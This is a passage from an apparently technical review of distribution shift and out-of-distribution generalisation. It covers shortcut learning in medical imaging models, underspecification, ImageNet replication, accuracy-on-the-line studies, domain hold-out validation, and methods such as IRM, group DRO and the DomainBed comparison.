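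Ordinary training favours a shortcut over the intended feature whenever the shortcut fits the training data better. Suppose a network can judge pneumonia from the lungs with 80% accuracy, and a mark left by the scanner matches the diagnosis for 95% of the training patients. Empirical risk minimisation selects the rule based on the mark, because its training error is 5%, compared with 20% for the rule based on the lungs. At a hospital where the mark is unrelated to the diagnosis, the selected rule is no better than chance.

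A held-out test set from the same source exposes overfitting but not a shortcut, because a shortcut is a real pattern in that source. More data from the same hospital only confirm the pattern, and stopping training early does not remove it. Zech and colleagues made the same distinction about their networks, which generalised within the hospitals that supplied the training data.

Testing at a second hospital reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Patients with a collapsed lung are often treated with a chest tube, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network that relies on the tube could pass a test at any hospital but would miss the untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most.

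The first Epic model may have had a similar weakness. It used antibiotics as an input, and an order for antibiotics usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not tell high-risk patients from low-risk ones before treatment began. Kapoor and Narayanan classed a similar problem, the use of blood-pressure medication to predict high blood pressure, as leakage. To find such a problem, a tester has to check what data the model had when its prediction would have been useful.

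### Underspecification

A shortcut arises when the training data favour the wrong feature, but in other cases the data favour no feature over another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere.

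To see how this happens, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the correct answer is x₁, and x₁ always equals x₂ in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 then predict perfectly. One training run might end with the weights 1 and 0, and another with 0.5 and 0.5. Both models would get perfect scores on any test set from the same source. In a new domain where x₂ is always 0, the first model is still perfect, but the second gives half the correct value. As with the daylight photographs in the previous section, the starting weights may determine which model a developer gets.

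D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test images was about 76% each time, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.1 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the images, the standard deviation was about 2.4 points, but when the brightness changed, the networks still differed by only a few tenths of a point. The researchers found similar differences between models trained for medical imaging and language tasks.

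A test result therefore applies only to the model that was tested, not to others trained the same way. If a developer validates a network at a second hospital and then retrains it with the same settings, the new model may respond differently to that hospital's scanner even if its ordinary test score is unchanged. D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding stress tests, which are designed around the conditions that matter in use.

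### A second ImageNet test set

Failures like these raise the question of whether ordinary test scores predict performance elsewhere at all. ImageNet was a natural place to look because researchers had been comparing models on the same test images for years, and such repeated use can fit models to a test set, as the first section explained. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) therefore built a new test set in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking photographs from the same website, Flickr, and asking paid workers which ones showed a given class.

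Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on the new test set of 10,000 images. Hoeffding's margin for a set of that size is 1.4 points, so the random choice of images cannot explain the fall. The order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test set corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new one. This is evidence against overfitting to the old test set, because the newest models should have lost the most if researchers had merely been adapting their models to the old images.

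The more likely cause is that the new images were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues measured difficulty by selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that an image showed its class. They made three versions of the test set. Average accuracy fell by about 12 points on the version that best matched the original frequencies and by about 3 on a version with a stricter minimum frequency. It rose by about 2 on a version with the images workers had chosen most often. The rule for selecting images, a detail easily left out of a dataset's description, therefore changed average accuracy by about 14 points.

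*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the matching was imperfect because a selection frequency based on a few workers is noisy. Some images entered the new set because they happened to score higher than their true frequency. Correcting for this left only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points lost unexplained. Most of the original drop therefore seems to come from a hidden difference between the two test sets, which supports the view that small shifts matter but makes the models look less fragile than the 11.7-point drop did.

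### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for the same pattern in many other shifts. They plotted each model's in-distribution (ID) accuracy against its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The points lay close to a straight line for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, for satellite photographs from new regions and later years, and for wildlife pictures from new cameras. Some of these datasets come from WILDS, which the next section describes. The relationship held across different kinds of model, training-set sizes and lengths of training. It was much weaker for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from a new hospital.

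The line is straight only after a change of scale. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so Miller and colleagues converted each accuracy a to Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A simple case shows why this scale is natural. Suppose that two equally common classes have features spread in bell curves around the points μ and −μ, with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

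ID accuracy = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) ).

If the new domain moves the class centres to αμ and −αμ and changes the spread to σ′, then

OOD accuracy = Φ( αθ·μ / (σ′‖θ‖) ), so Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = (ασ/σ′) · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy).

The factor ασ/σ′ does not depend on θ, so every linear classifier lies on the same line. This kind of shift makes the task harder for all of them in the same way, as a blurrier camera might.

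The line makes it possible to separate two reasons for a high OOD score. A model may simply be better in general, or it may lose less than other models do when the data change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to measure only the second:

effective robustness of f = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f),

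where β gives the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with that ID accuracy. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used this measure for the pretrained models in the previous section.

Suppose that ordinary models with 70% ID accuracy reach 58% on a shifted test set, and those with 80% reach 70%. The line through these points predicts 64% for a model with 75% ID accuracy. A new model with 75% ID accuracy and 69% OOD accuracy would then have an effective robustness of 5 points. On the bell-curve scale, the prediction would be 63.9%, but the choice of scale matters more at high accuracies. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the plain line predicts 88% and the rescaled one 91%.

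A model with 85% ID and 76% OOD accuracy lies on the plain line, so its effective robustness is zero. It is still the better choice for the shifted data, because 76% is more than 69%. Effective robustness helps researchers judge whether a training method raises OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy predicts, but OOD accuracy itself is more useful to a developer choosing a model.

Taori and colleagues compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Most methods meant to increase robustness gave little or no effective robustness to natural shifts, even when they helped against artificial corruptions. The main exceptions were some of the models trained on larger and more varied datasets.

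### Where the line breaks

The derivation above assumed that the shift scales all features equally. With a shortcut, it does not. Take two features with a spread of 1, each centred on 1 for one class and on −1 for the other. In the new domain the first feature is unchanged, but the second, which is the shortcut, points the opposite way. Three classifiers give the following results:

| Weights (intended feature, shortcut) | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy if the shortcut reverses | OOD accuracy if it weakens to 0.8 |
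|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 1, 0.5 | 91.0% | 67.3% | 89.5% |
| 1, 1 | 92.1% | 50.0% | 89.8% |

When the shortcut reverses in the new domain, the classifier with the highest in-distribution accuracy performs worst there, so a developer who chooses by validation score would pick it.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) showed in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such reversals also occur in real data. They argue that earlier studies could miss the pattern because ordinary training tends to produce models that rely on the same features and differ mainly in how well they use them. When Teney and colleagues deliberately trained models to differ from one another, some had lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy. Choosing models by ID accuracy, which is common even in research on robustness, discards these models before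 anyone tests them on OOD data. Zech and colleagues had already found a similar reversal with the five datasets they constructed, though there the training and internal test data changed along with the network.

Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line*, found that ID and OOD accuracy can also become negatively correlated when the training data combine wrong labels with many irrelevant features. A model has to use the irrelevant features to fit the wrong labels. This does little harm in the original domain, where those features hardly vary, but it causes errors in domains where they vary more. Larger datasets did not necessarily solve the problem. Wrong labels are common in medicine, where programs often extract diagnoses from written reports, as they did for the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays.

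Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that if shortcuts harm OOD accuracy, a test set that exposes them should weaken the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy. They derived conditions under which a shift reveals that a model depends on a shortcut, and found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined still show this correlation, known as accuracy on the line. Such benchmarks may contain a genuine shift, but they can't be used to distinguish models that use shortcuts from those that don't.

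The last column of the table shows how this can happen. There, the shortcut only weakens in the new domain, with its centres moving from 1 and −1 to 0.8 and −0.8. The classifiers that use it still do better than the one that ignores it, so a researcher with only this test set would conclude that relying on the shortcut makes a model more robust.

Miller's and Teney's findings are compatible. In-distribution (ID) accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on a new domain when that domain is harder in the same way for every model. It is a poor guide when the new domain changes how a feature relates to the label and some models use that feature more than others. ID accuracy alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

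### From one shift to another

Testing a model on one OOD dataset measures how well it generalises to that dataset. Researchers often hope the result also indicates how it will do on others, assuming that a model which passes has learned the task properly. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with two families of open language models, OPT and OLMo2, on the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They fine-tuned each model on up to 128 examples from one dataset and tested it on seven others, some of which were designed to catch models that rely on superficial cues.

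The largest models did well on some test sets and no better than guessing on others. These are the results after fine-tuning on 128 examples from SNLI, one of the two training datasets:

| Test set | OPT, 30 billion parameters | OLMo2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing gives 50%. The two models are almost equal on SNLI and MNLI, but OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points ahead on PAWS. A researcher who tested only on SciTail would therefore have reached the opposite conclusion from one who tested only on PAWS.

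Boglioni and colleagues also measured how closely the test sets agree. They saved each model at several points during fine-tuning and predicted its score on every OOD test set from its ID score at that point. The residual is the actual score minus the predicted score, which is the same idea as effective robustness. If the ID score predicts 70% on one test set and 60% on another, and the model gets 75% and 55%, its residuals are +5 and −5. They then correlated the residuals for each pair of test sets over the course of training. Correlating the raw scores would have been misleading, because a model that improves in general improves on almost every test set.

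The correlations followed no consistent pattern. Results on the same two test sets could be positively correlated for one model and negatively for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations. Doing better than expected on one distribution shift therefore did not reliably predict doing better than expected on another.

The study covers a single task, small fine-tuning sets and models of up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers could not rule out that the pretraining data included some of the test sentences. The results do not show that robustness to one kind of shift is unrelated to robustness to another in general, but they count against the common practice of calling a model robust after one OOD test.

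### Predicting accuracy without labels

If neither the ID score nor another OOD test is a dependable guide, a hospital could try to estimate a model's accuracy from its own unlabelled data. One simple method, average thresholded confidence, uses the model's confidence in each answer. Suppose the model is right on 90% of the labelled validation images. The developer finds the level that the model's confidence exceeds on 90% of those images, then measures the share of new images on which it exceeds that level. If the share is 75%, the predicted accuracy is 75%. Another method measures how often different models agree on the new data, since models that agree more often tend to be more accurate.

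Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 OOD datasets and 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, they used rank correlation to measure how well each method ordered the models. A correlation of 1 means a perfect order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. They called a method effective if its correlation was above 0.7.

| Test data | Type of shift | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Effective methods, out of ten |
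|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Recht's new photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| iWildCam | New wildlife cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Tissue from a new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CheXpert | A patient group the models serve badly | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

Most methods did well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on most, but were unreliable on natural shifts. They did worst when the test set was a subgroup that breaks a pattern in the training data. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, six of the ten methods had negative correlations.

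Yu and colleagues suggest that overconfidence is the reason. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, most people with blond hair are women, and models tend to classify blond men as not blond, and to do so with high confidence. A method that treats high confidence as a sign of accuracy will then favour models that are wrong. To check this, they also tested five methods on subgroups of another dataset that did not involve a shortcut, where the average correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79.

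The pattern fits the theory from 2010. A change in the images alone shows up in unlabelled data, and nine of the ten methods were effective on one dataset where mainly the backgrounds changed. But unlabelled data may not show a change in the relation between image and label, as in the earlier example of cats and dogs with swapped labels. They are therefore least helpful for finding the kind of failure that ordinary test sets also miss.

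Even a perfect rank correlation only identifies the best model, which may still not be good enough. A small labelled sample from the new site gives a direct estimate of accuracy. By Hoeffding's bound, 400 randomly chosen cases are enough to estimate it to within 6.8 percentage points with 95% confidence, regardless of the shift or the shortcuts the model uses.

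## Holding out whole domains, 2017–2021

Developers often want to estimate how well a model will work at a new hospital before they have labelled data from it. If their data already come from several hospitals, they can train on all but one and test on the one they left out. This is cross-validation with hospitals in place of random folds. In 2017 David Roberts and other ecologists recommended splits of this kind for any data structured by time, space or group. By 2021 researchers could also compare training methods on collections of datasets with whole domains held out.

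### Matching the split to the future use

Random folds test a model on records from the same patients, places and period as its training data. If the model will be used on new patients, places or periods, the developer should hold out whole patients, places or periods to match.

Grouped folds keep all of a patient's records in the same fold, so they test the model on new patients from the same hospitals. If 100 patients have ten images each and the images are split at random into five folds instead, then for each test image, an average of about seven of the patient's other nine images are in the training set. The model can then recognise the patient instead of the disease.

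Spatial blocks do the same for places. Forest plots 100 metres apart have similar soil, weather and trees, so a model tested on random plots can do well by copying the nearest training plot. Holding out whole squares of the map, wider than the distance over which plots resemble each other, imitates a survey of a new area. Roberts and colleagues warned that blocks can also make the test too hard. If the only mountain lies in the held-out block, the model has to extrapolate to elevations missing from its training data, which it would not have to do when filling gaps between existing plots.

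A forward-in-time split involves training a model on past data and testing it on later data, for instance training on data up to 2023 and testing on data from 2024. This imitates continued use at the same sites. Some training records near the boundary need purging, a practice common in financial forecasting. If the label is a complication within 30 days of surgery, a model trained on 1 January could not have used the outcomes of most December operations, because the 30 days had not yet passed. The developer should therefore drop training records whose 30 days run into the test period.

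Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out a whole hospital, country or camera at a time, and imitates use at a site that supplied no training data.

| Held out | Future use it imitates |
|---|---|
| Random records | More records from the same patients, places and period |
| All records of some patients | New patients at the same hospitals |
| A block of the map | An area nobody has surveyed |
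| The latest period | Next year at the same sites |
| A whole hospital or country | A site that supplied no training data |

### An example with four hospitals

A hypothetical dataset has 1,000 chest X-rays from each of four hospitals. Each hospital marks urgent patients' images in its own way, and the mark matches the diagnosis in 95% of cases. With random folds, every training set contains images from all four hospitals, so the model learns all four marks and misclassifies about 5% of the test images. The naive margin of error, based on 4,000 images, is only 0.7 percentage points.

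When the developer holds out one hospital, the model has not seen that hospital's mark and has to judge the lungs. If the developer holds out each of the four hospitals in turn, the model might err on 12%, 16%, 20% and 32% of their images. The average is 20%, four times the first estimate of 5%. That estimate was correct, but only for new patients at the same four hospitals.

The 20% is a very uncertain estimate of the error rate at hospitals in general, because it averages only four hospitals. Their standard deviation is 8.6 points, so the standard error is 8.6/√4 = 4.3 points. With four values, a 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors either way, from about 6% to 34%. The interval assumes that the hospitals are a random sample and that their error rates are roughly normally distributed. The 95% interval for the error rate at a fifth hospital, under the same assumptions, runs from zero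 to about 51%.

Adding more patients from the same hospitals would barely narrow the interval for the average error rate. A thousand images from each hospital are already enough to estimate its error rate to within two or three points, and the rest of the spread reflects real differences between hospitals. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take more than 70 hospitals.

A bound from statistical theory has the same feature. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, treat domains as independent draws from a larger population of domains. With n training domains of m examples each, and losses between 0 and 1, the expected risk on a new domain exceeds the training error by at most two terms for the flexibility of the model plus

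3√( ln(2/δ) / (2mn) ) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ),

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. At 95% confidence, four hospitals with 1,000 patients each give 0.07 for the first of these terms and 2.2 for the second. The bound is therefore useless here, and a hundred times as many patients would shrink only the first term. Getting the second down to 0.1 would take almost 2,000 hospitals.

A developer with data from four hospitals should therefore report all four results. The 32% is a real failure at one hospital, and investigating its cause may be more useful than the average.

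### Three Japanese hospitals

Clinical researchers call the procedure internal–external cross-validation. In *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery*, Nishino, Mase and colleagues (2026) applied it to 35,702 surgical admissions at three Nippon Medical School hospitals. The models predict whether a patient will die in hospital or have another major complication, most often an infection, within 30 days of surgery. This happened to 10.9% of the patients.

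In each round the researchers developed the models at two hospitals and tested them at the third. They used only data from the two development hospitals to fill in missing values, tune the models and adjust the predicted probabilities, which avoids the leakage described earlier. They compared logistic regression with two methods based on decision trees. As a reference, they also ran a random 80:20 split and a split by date, with training data up to December 2023 and test data from January 2024 to March 2025.

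| Test, models with data from during and after surgery | AUROC | Calibration slope (ideal: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital held out | 0.810–0.817 | 0.875–0.902 |
| Random split | 0.808–0.825 | 0.887–0.954 |
| Later period, same hospitals | 0.826–0.838 | 1.000–1.048 |

Holding out a hospital hardly changed the AUROC. The pooled figure is also more trustworthy than the one in the pneumonia study, because the three hospitals had similar complication rates, from 9.7% to 11.8%, so a model could gain little by recognising the hospital.

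The predicted probabilities transferred less well to new hospitals. A calibration slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. On later patients from the same hospitals, the slopes were close to the ideal value of 1. On patients from a held-out hospital, the models usually exaggerated differences in risk, and they overestimated risk overall. At the smallest hospital, however, logistic regression had a slope of 1.238, which means its predictions were not extreme enough. AUROC does not detect these errors because it depends only on how patients are ranked by predicted risk. A new hospital could use these models to decide whom to reassess first, but it should recalibrate them on its own patients before relying on a predicted risk of, say, 20%.

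The study did not test the harder transfers. All three hospitals are referral centres in one academic network, under the same payment system, so Nishino and colleagues describe the validation as semi-external. They excluded emergency operations, and 85% of their patients were healthy or had only mild disease. No test combined a new hospital with a later period, and no doctor has yet used the predictions in care. The published margins of error, less than 0.01 either way for the AUROC, account for the sampling of patients but not the choice of hospitals.

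### WILDS

A single study shows how one model copes with one change. To compare training methods, researchers need many datasets with held-out domains, and until 2020 most of these contained artificial changes, such as coloured digits, or unlikely ones, such as training on cartoons and testing on photographs. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, assembled ten datasets with changes that users of such models really face. Specialists in each field helped to choose the splits and the measures of success. Six of the ten show the range:

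| Task | Held out for testing | Size of the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Naming animals in wildlife photographs | New cameras | 203,029 photos, 323 cameras |
| Finding tumours in tissue images | A new hospital | 455,954 images, 5 hospitals |
| Predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests | New molecular structures | 437,929 molecules, 120,084 structural groups |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images | New countries | 19,669 images, 23 countries |
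| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years | 523,846 images, 16 years, 5 regions |
| Rating product reviews | New reviewers | 539,502 reviews, 2,586 reviewers |

Some of the datasets test models on new domains, and others test whether a model performs well on all the domains it was trained on. The land-use task does both. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 onwards, and the score is the accuracy in the region of the world where the model does worst. An ordinary model classified 55.3% of the later images from the Americas correctly, but only 32.8% of those from Africa, which supplied far fewer training images. For product reviews, the score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, so high accuracy for most reviewers cannot offset poor accuracy for one in ten.

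Koh and colleagues found that ordinary training gave substantially worse results out of distribution than in distribution on every WILDS dataset, and that existing methods for coping with distribution shift did not close the gap. The drop appeared on every dataset partly because they selected only datasets with a large drop. They left out several where the expected drop did not appear, including one on recognising objects in driving scenes from different places. WILDS therefore shows that real shifts can seriously harm performance, but it does not estimate how often they do.

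The number of domains also varies greatly. Results from dozens of unseen cameras are some evidence about cameras in general. The tumour dataset has nearly half a million images but only five hospitals, and a test at one of them has the same weakness as the four-hospital example.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Ordinary training on data from several hospitals pools the records and discards the information about which hospital each came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, argued that this information can expose a shortcut. If the relation between a feature and the label differs between training domains, it will probably differ again in a new one, so a feature whose relation to the label is the same in every training domain is a safer basis for prediction.

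Their method, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), splits a model into two parts. The first part, Φ, turns an input into features, and the second, w, turns the features into a prediction. With R_d for the risk in training domain d, the aim is to

minimise Σ_d R_d(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best possible classifier on the features Φ in every training domain at once.

If the best use of a feature differs between two hospitals, no single w can be best in both, and Φ has to drop that feature. This condition is hard to compute, so the practical version replaces it with a penalty:

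minimise Σ_d [ R_d(f) + λ · (slope of R_d(w·f) at w = 1)² ].

Here w is a number that multiplies the model's output. If scaling all predictions slightly up or down would lower the loss in some domain, the slope of the loss with respect to w is not zero there, so the model is not yet the best one for that domain. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty for a nonzero slope.

In the best-known test, a model must tell the handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. The researchers reverse a random 25% of the labels, so a model that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. They then colour each digit red or green so that the colour agrees with the label for 80% of the images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain.

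Pooled training favours colour, which is right for 85% of the training images. A model that relies on colour alone will have a confidence of about 85%, which is 5 points too high in the first domain and 5 points too low in the second. For the usual logarithmic loss, the two slopes are 0.087 and −0.087, and their squares add up to a penalty of 0.015. A model that relies on the shape of the digit is right for 75% of the images in both domains, so with a confidence of 75% it has no penalty. Its loss, summed over the two domains, is 0.28 higher than the colour model's. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a later method of the same family, reports that the original experiment set λ to about 91,000. At that value the colour model's penalty is about 1,370, far more than the 0.28 difference in loss, so the shape model has the lower total.

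| Training method | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRM recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, without the developer having to identify colour as the problem. Removing the colour worked even better, but a developer has to know that colour is the problem to do that.

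This is the best case for IRM because a feature with a stable relation to the label exists and the shortcut's strength varies between the training domains. If the colour had agreed with the label 85% of the time in both domains, the colour model would have had no penalty either, and nothing in the data would have shown that colour was unreliable. The variation must also be large enough to measure. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that IRM finds relations that hold in all domains, given enough sufficiently different training domains. The number required grows with the number of input features. If the model reduces 100 features to ten independent combinations, the theorem requires at least 100 domains. They did not prove this for neural networks, though two domains were enough in the digit experiment.

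IRM did less well in other experiments with coloured digits. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) swapped the roles, so that colour, not the digit, had the stable relation to the label, and the failures of the practical penalty became more evident. In *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020), which used a different colouring scheme, IRM did no better than ordinary training with either of two ways of dividing the data into domains, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

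### Minimising the worst group's error

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Shiori Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2019, changes the objective instead of looking for stable features. Ordinary training minimises the average error, in which a large group counts for more than a small one. Group DRO looks for the model f that minimises the error of whichever group g fares worst:

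minimise max_g R_g(f).

During training, the algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of the groups with the highest current loss.

The pedestrian detector in the importance-weighting example erred on 2% of day images and 20% of night images, or 3.8% of its mostly daylight training data. Suppose a second detector errs on 6% of day images and 9% of night images, or 6.3% of the same data. Ordinary training selects the first detector because its average error is lower, while group DRO selects the second because its error on night images, the worse group for both detectors, is 9% rather than 20%. If half of all driving takes place at night, the second detector errs on 7.5% of images, compared with 11% for the first.

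Group DRO works best when future data contains the same groups as the training data, but in unknown proportions. In that case, lowering the worst group's error lowers the upper limit on the overall error for every mixture of those groups. The method offers no such guarantee for a group missing from the training data.

Whether group DRO removes a shortcut depends on how the groups are chosen. If the groups are the two training domains of the coloured digits, the colour rule misclassifies 20% of the images in the worse domain and the shape rule 25%, so group DRO keeps the colour rule. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a more general result. Under mild conditions, minimising the worst domain's error is equivalent to ordinary training with the domains weighted differently, and no weighting of these two domains makes shape the better choice. If the groups are instead combinations of label and colour,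 the colour rule misclassifies every image in the groups where colour and label disagree, while the shape rule misclassifies 25% in each group, so group DRO chooses shape. But to form these groups, a developer must already suspect that colour is a shortcut and have recorded it for every training image.

Large networks are also a problem for the method, because they can fit all their training data perfectly. Training error is then zero in every group, so there is nothing to balance. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stressed the need for strong regularisation, which limits how closely the network can fit the training data.

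### DomainBed

By 2020 researchers had proposed dozens of algorithms for learning from several domains, and most papers reported an improvement on earlier work. The comparisons were hard to trust because researchers used different networks and tuning methods, and some did not report how they had tuned. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both worked on IRM, tested nine algorithms under equal conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*.

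DomainBed, the researchers' test collection, has seven image datasets. Two consist of altered digits, and the others include wildlife photographs from different cameras and objects shown in photographs, drawings and paintings. The researchers hid one domain at a time, trained on the rest, and tried 20 random choices of settings for every algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

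No data from the hidden domain are available for choosing among the 20 settings, so they compared three rules. The first uses a validation set from the training domains, and the second uses leave-one-domain-out cross-validation among them. The third uses labelled data from the hidden domain itself. This is not a legitimate method, but it shows what better selection might achieve. The table gives the average accuracy over the seven datasets for five of the algorithms. CORAL and MMD push the network towards features with similar distributions in all domains.

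| Algorithm | Validation in training domains | Leave one domain out | Validation in hidden domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MMD | 66.8% | 64.7% | 69.4% |

No algorithm beat plain ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. ERM also beat the best previously published results on four datasets, scoring 85.7% against 84.5% on the set of photographs, cartoons, sketches and art, for instance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz credit a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which means altering training images at random. Turning some pictures grey, for example, makes a network less likely to rely on colour. They add that the same techniques might also improve rival methods.

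Group DRO trails ERM by 1.5 points in the first column, and about 1.1 of those points come from the large DomainNet dataset, where it scored 33.7% against ERM's 41.2%. The effect of the selection rule also depends heavily on one dataset, the coloured digits. Without them, ERM averages 69.5%, 68.7% and 70.7% under the three rules, so leave-one-domain-out lowers the average by less than a point instead of three.

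On the coloured digits, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% when settings were chosen on validation data from the training domains. The scores were 36.3% and 34.2% with leave-one-domain-out selection, and 70.2% and 58.5% with selection on data from the hidden domain. Only this last method gave IRM its advantage of almost 12 points. The colour rule is right more often in the training domains than in the hidden one, so validating on the training domains favours settings at which IRM still relies on colour. Leave-one-domain-out fails for a different reason. With three domains, hiding one for testing and holding out another for validation leaves only one for training, and no method can detect from a single domain that the colour's reliability varies. An algorithm for new domains is therefore incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's first recommendation stated.

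### The dispute since DomainBed

Li and colleagues agree that ERM is hard to beat but recommend tuning it differently. Their bound has two terms for the model's flexibility, one that depends on the number of examples and one that depends on the much smaller number of domains. A model for new domains should therefore be simpler, or more strongly regularised, than one for more data from the old domains. A validation set from the old domains will not show that a simpler model is needed, because it gives too optimistic an estimate of performance in new ones. They conclude that developers should use ERM with regularisation and choose the regularisation strength by leave-one-domain-out cross-validation.

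This contradicts the second column of the DomainBed table. Li and colleagues attribute the conflict to imprecise tuning, since 20 random settings cover a deep network's many options only sparsely. When they repeated the comparison with linear models on fixed, pretrained features, where they could control the complexity exactly, leave-one-domain-out was the better rule. They also suggest that the erratic results of the other algorithms reflect how much each one happens to restrict the model. Linear models on fixed features are much simpler than networks whose every weight changes in training, so the linear result does not settle which rule is better for those networks. A leave-one-domain-out estimate based on three or four domains is also very noisy, although some of the noise cancels when a developer compares two settings on the same domains.

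Another reply concerns DomainBed's datasets. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves point out that in six of the seven, the domain changes how the images look but probably not which label belongs to which image. Arjovsky and colleagues had already expected ERM to do well in such cases, because people who label images by looking at them apply much the same rule everywhere, and a model can learn that rule from pooled data. Arjovsky and colleagues saw more promise for IRM where the label comes from another source, as when a model predicts a biopsy result from an X-ray.

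Salaudeen and colleagues supported this criticism in 2025, when they found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined cannot reveal reliance on shortcuts. If the finding is right, the tie between ERM and its rivals is weak evidence about how they compare under shifts that reverse a shortcut. This does not show that the rivals are better. Researchers still need to show that they outperform ERM on real data with such shifts, using settings chosen without access to the test domain.

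Holding out domains has also proved useful for testing models trained in the ordinary way, like those at Nippon Medical School, but such tests are still uncommon in surgical prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Postoperative Nausea and Vomiting Among Surgical Patients* cites Arina and colleagues' review of 103 studies that predict outcomes around surgery. Most of those studies evaluated their models within a single centre, and only a small minority tested them at several outside hospitals.

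## Diverse training data, 2017–2026

Since no algorithm in the DomainBed comparison clearly beat ordinary training, many developers have tried to improve the data instead. They collect examples from more places, alter the examples they have, or generate new ones in a simulator.

### Coverage and broken correlations

Diverse data cover more of the conditions in which a model will be used. Suppose hospitals use ten makes of scanner, all equally common, and each hospital has only one make. Data from one hospital then cover 10% of the makes, however many patients they include. Data from n randomly chosen hospitals cover 1 − 0.9ⁿ of the makes on average, which is 41% for five hospitals and 88% for twenty.

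Diverse data can also break the correlations that shortcuts depend on. Suppose a network is trained to tell cows from camels using photographs from one source. The background matches the animal in 95% of the images, with cows on grass and camels on sand, while the network can classify 80% correctly from the animal's shape. Ordinary training therefore favours the background, as it favoured the scanner's mark in the earlier example.

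The developer now adds an equally large second source, in which the background matches the animal in only 5% of images. The background then matches in 50% of the pooled images, so it predicts the animal no better than guessing, and training favours the shape.

Few real sources reverse a pattern so completely, but a weaker change can be enough. If the background is unrelated to the animal in the second source, it matches in 50% of those images and in 72.5% of the pooled ones. Its error rate of 27.5% is still higher than the shape's 20%. If the second source supplies a share s of the images, the background is right in 95% − 45% × s of them, which falls below the shape's 80% once s exceeds one third. A network could also combine the two clues, but if their errors are independent, the best it can do is use the more reliable clue whenever they disagree, which leads to the same outcome.

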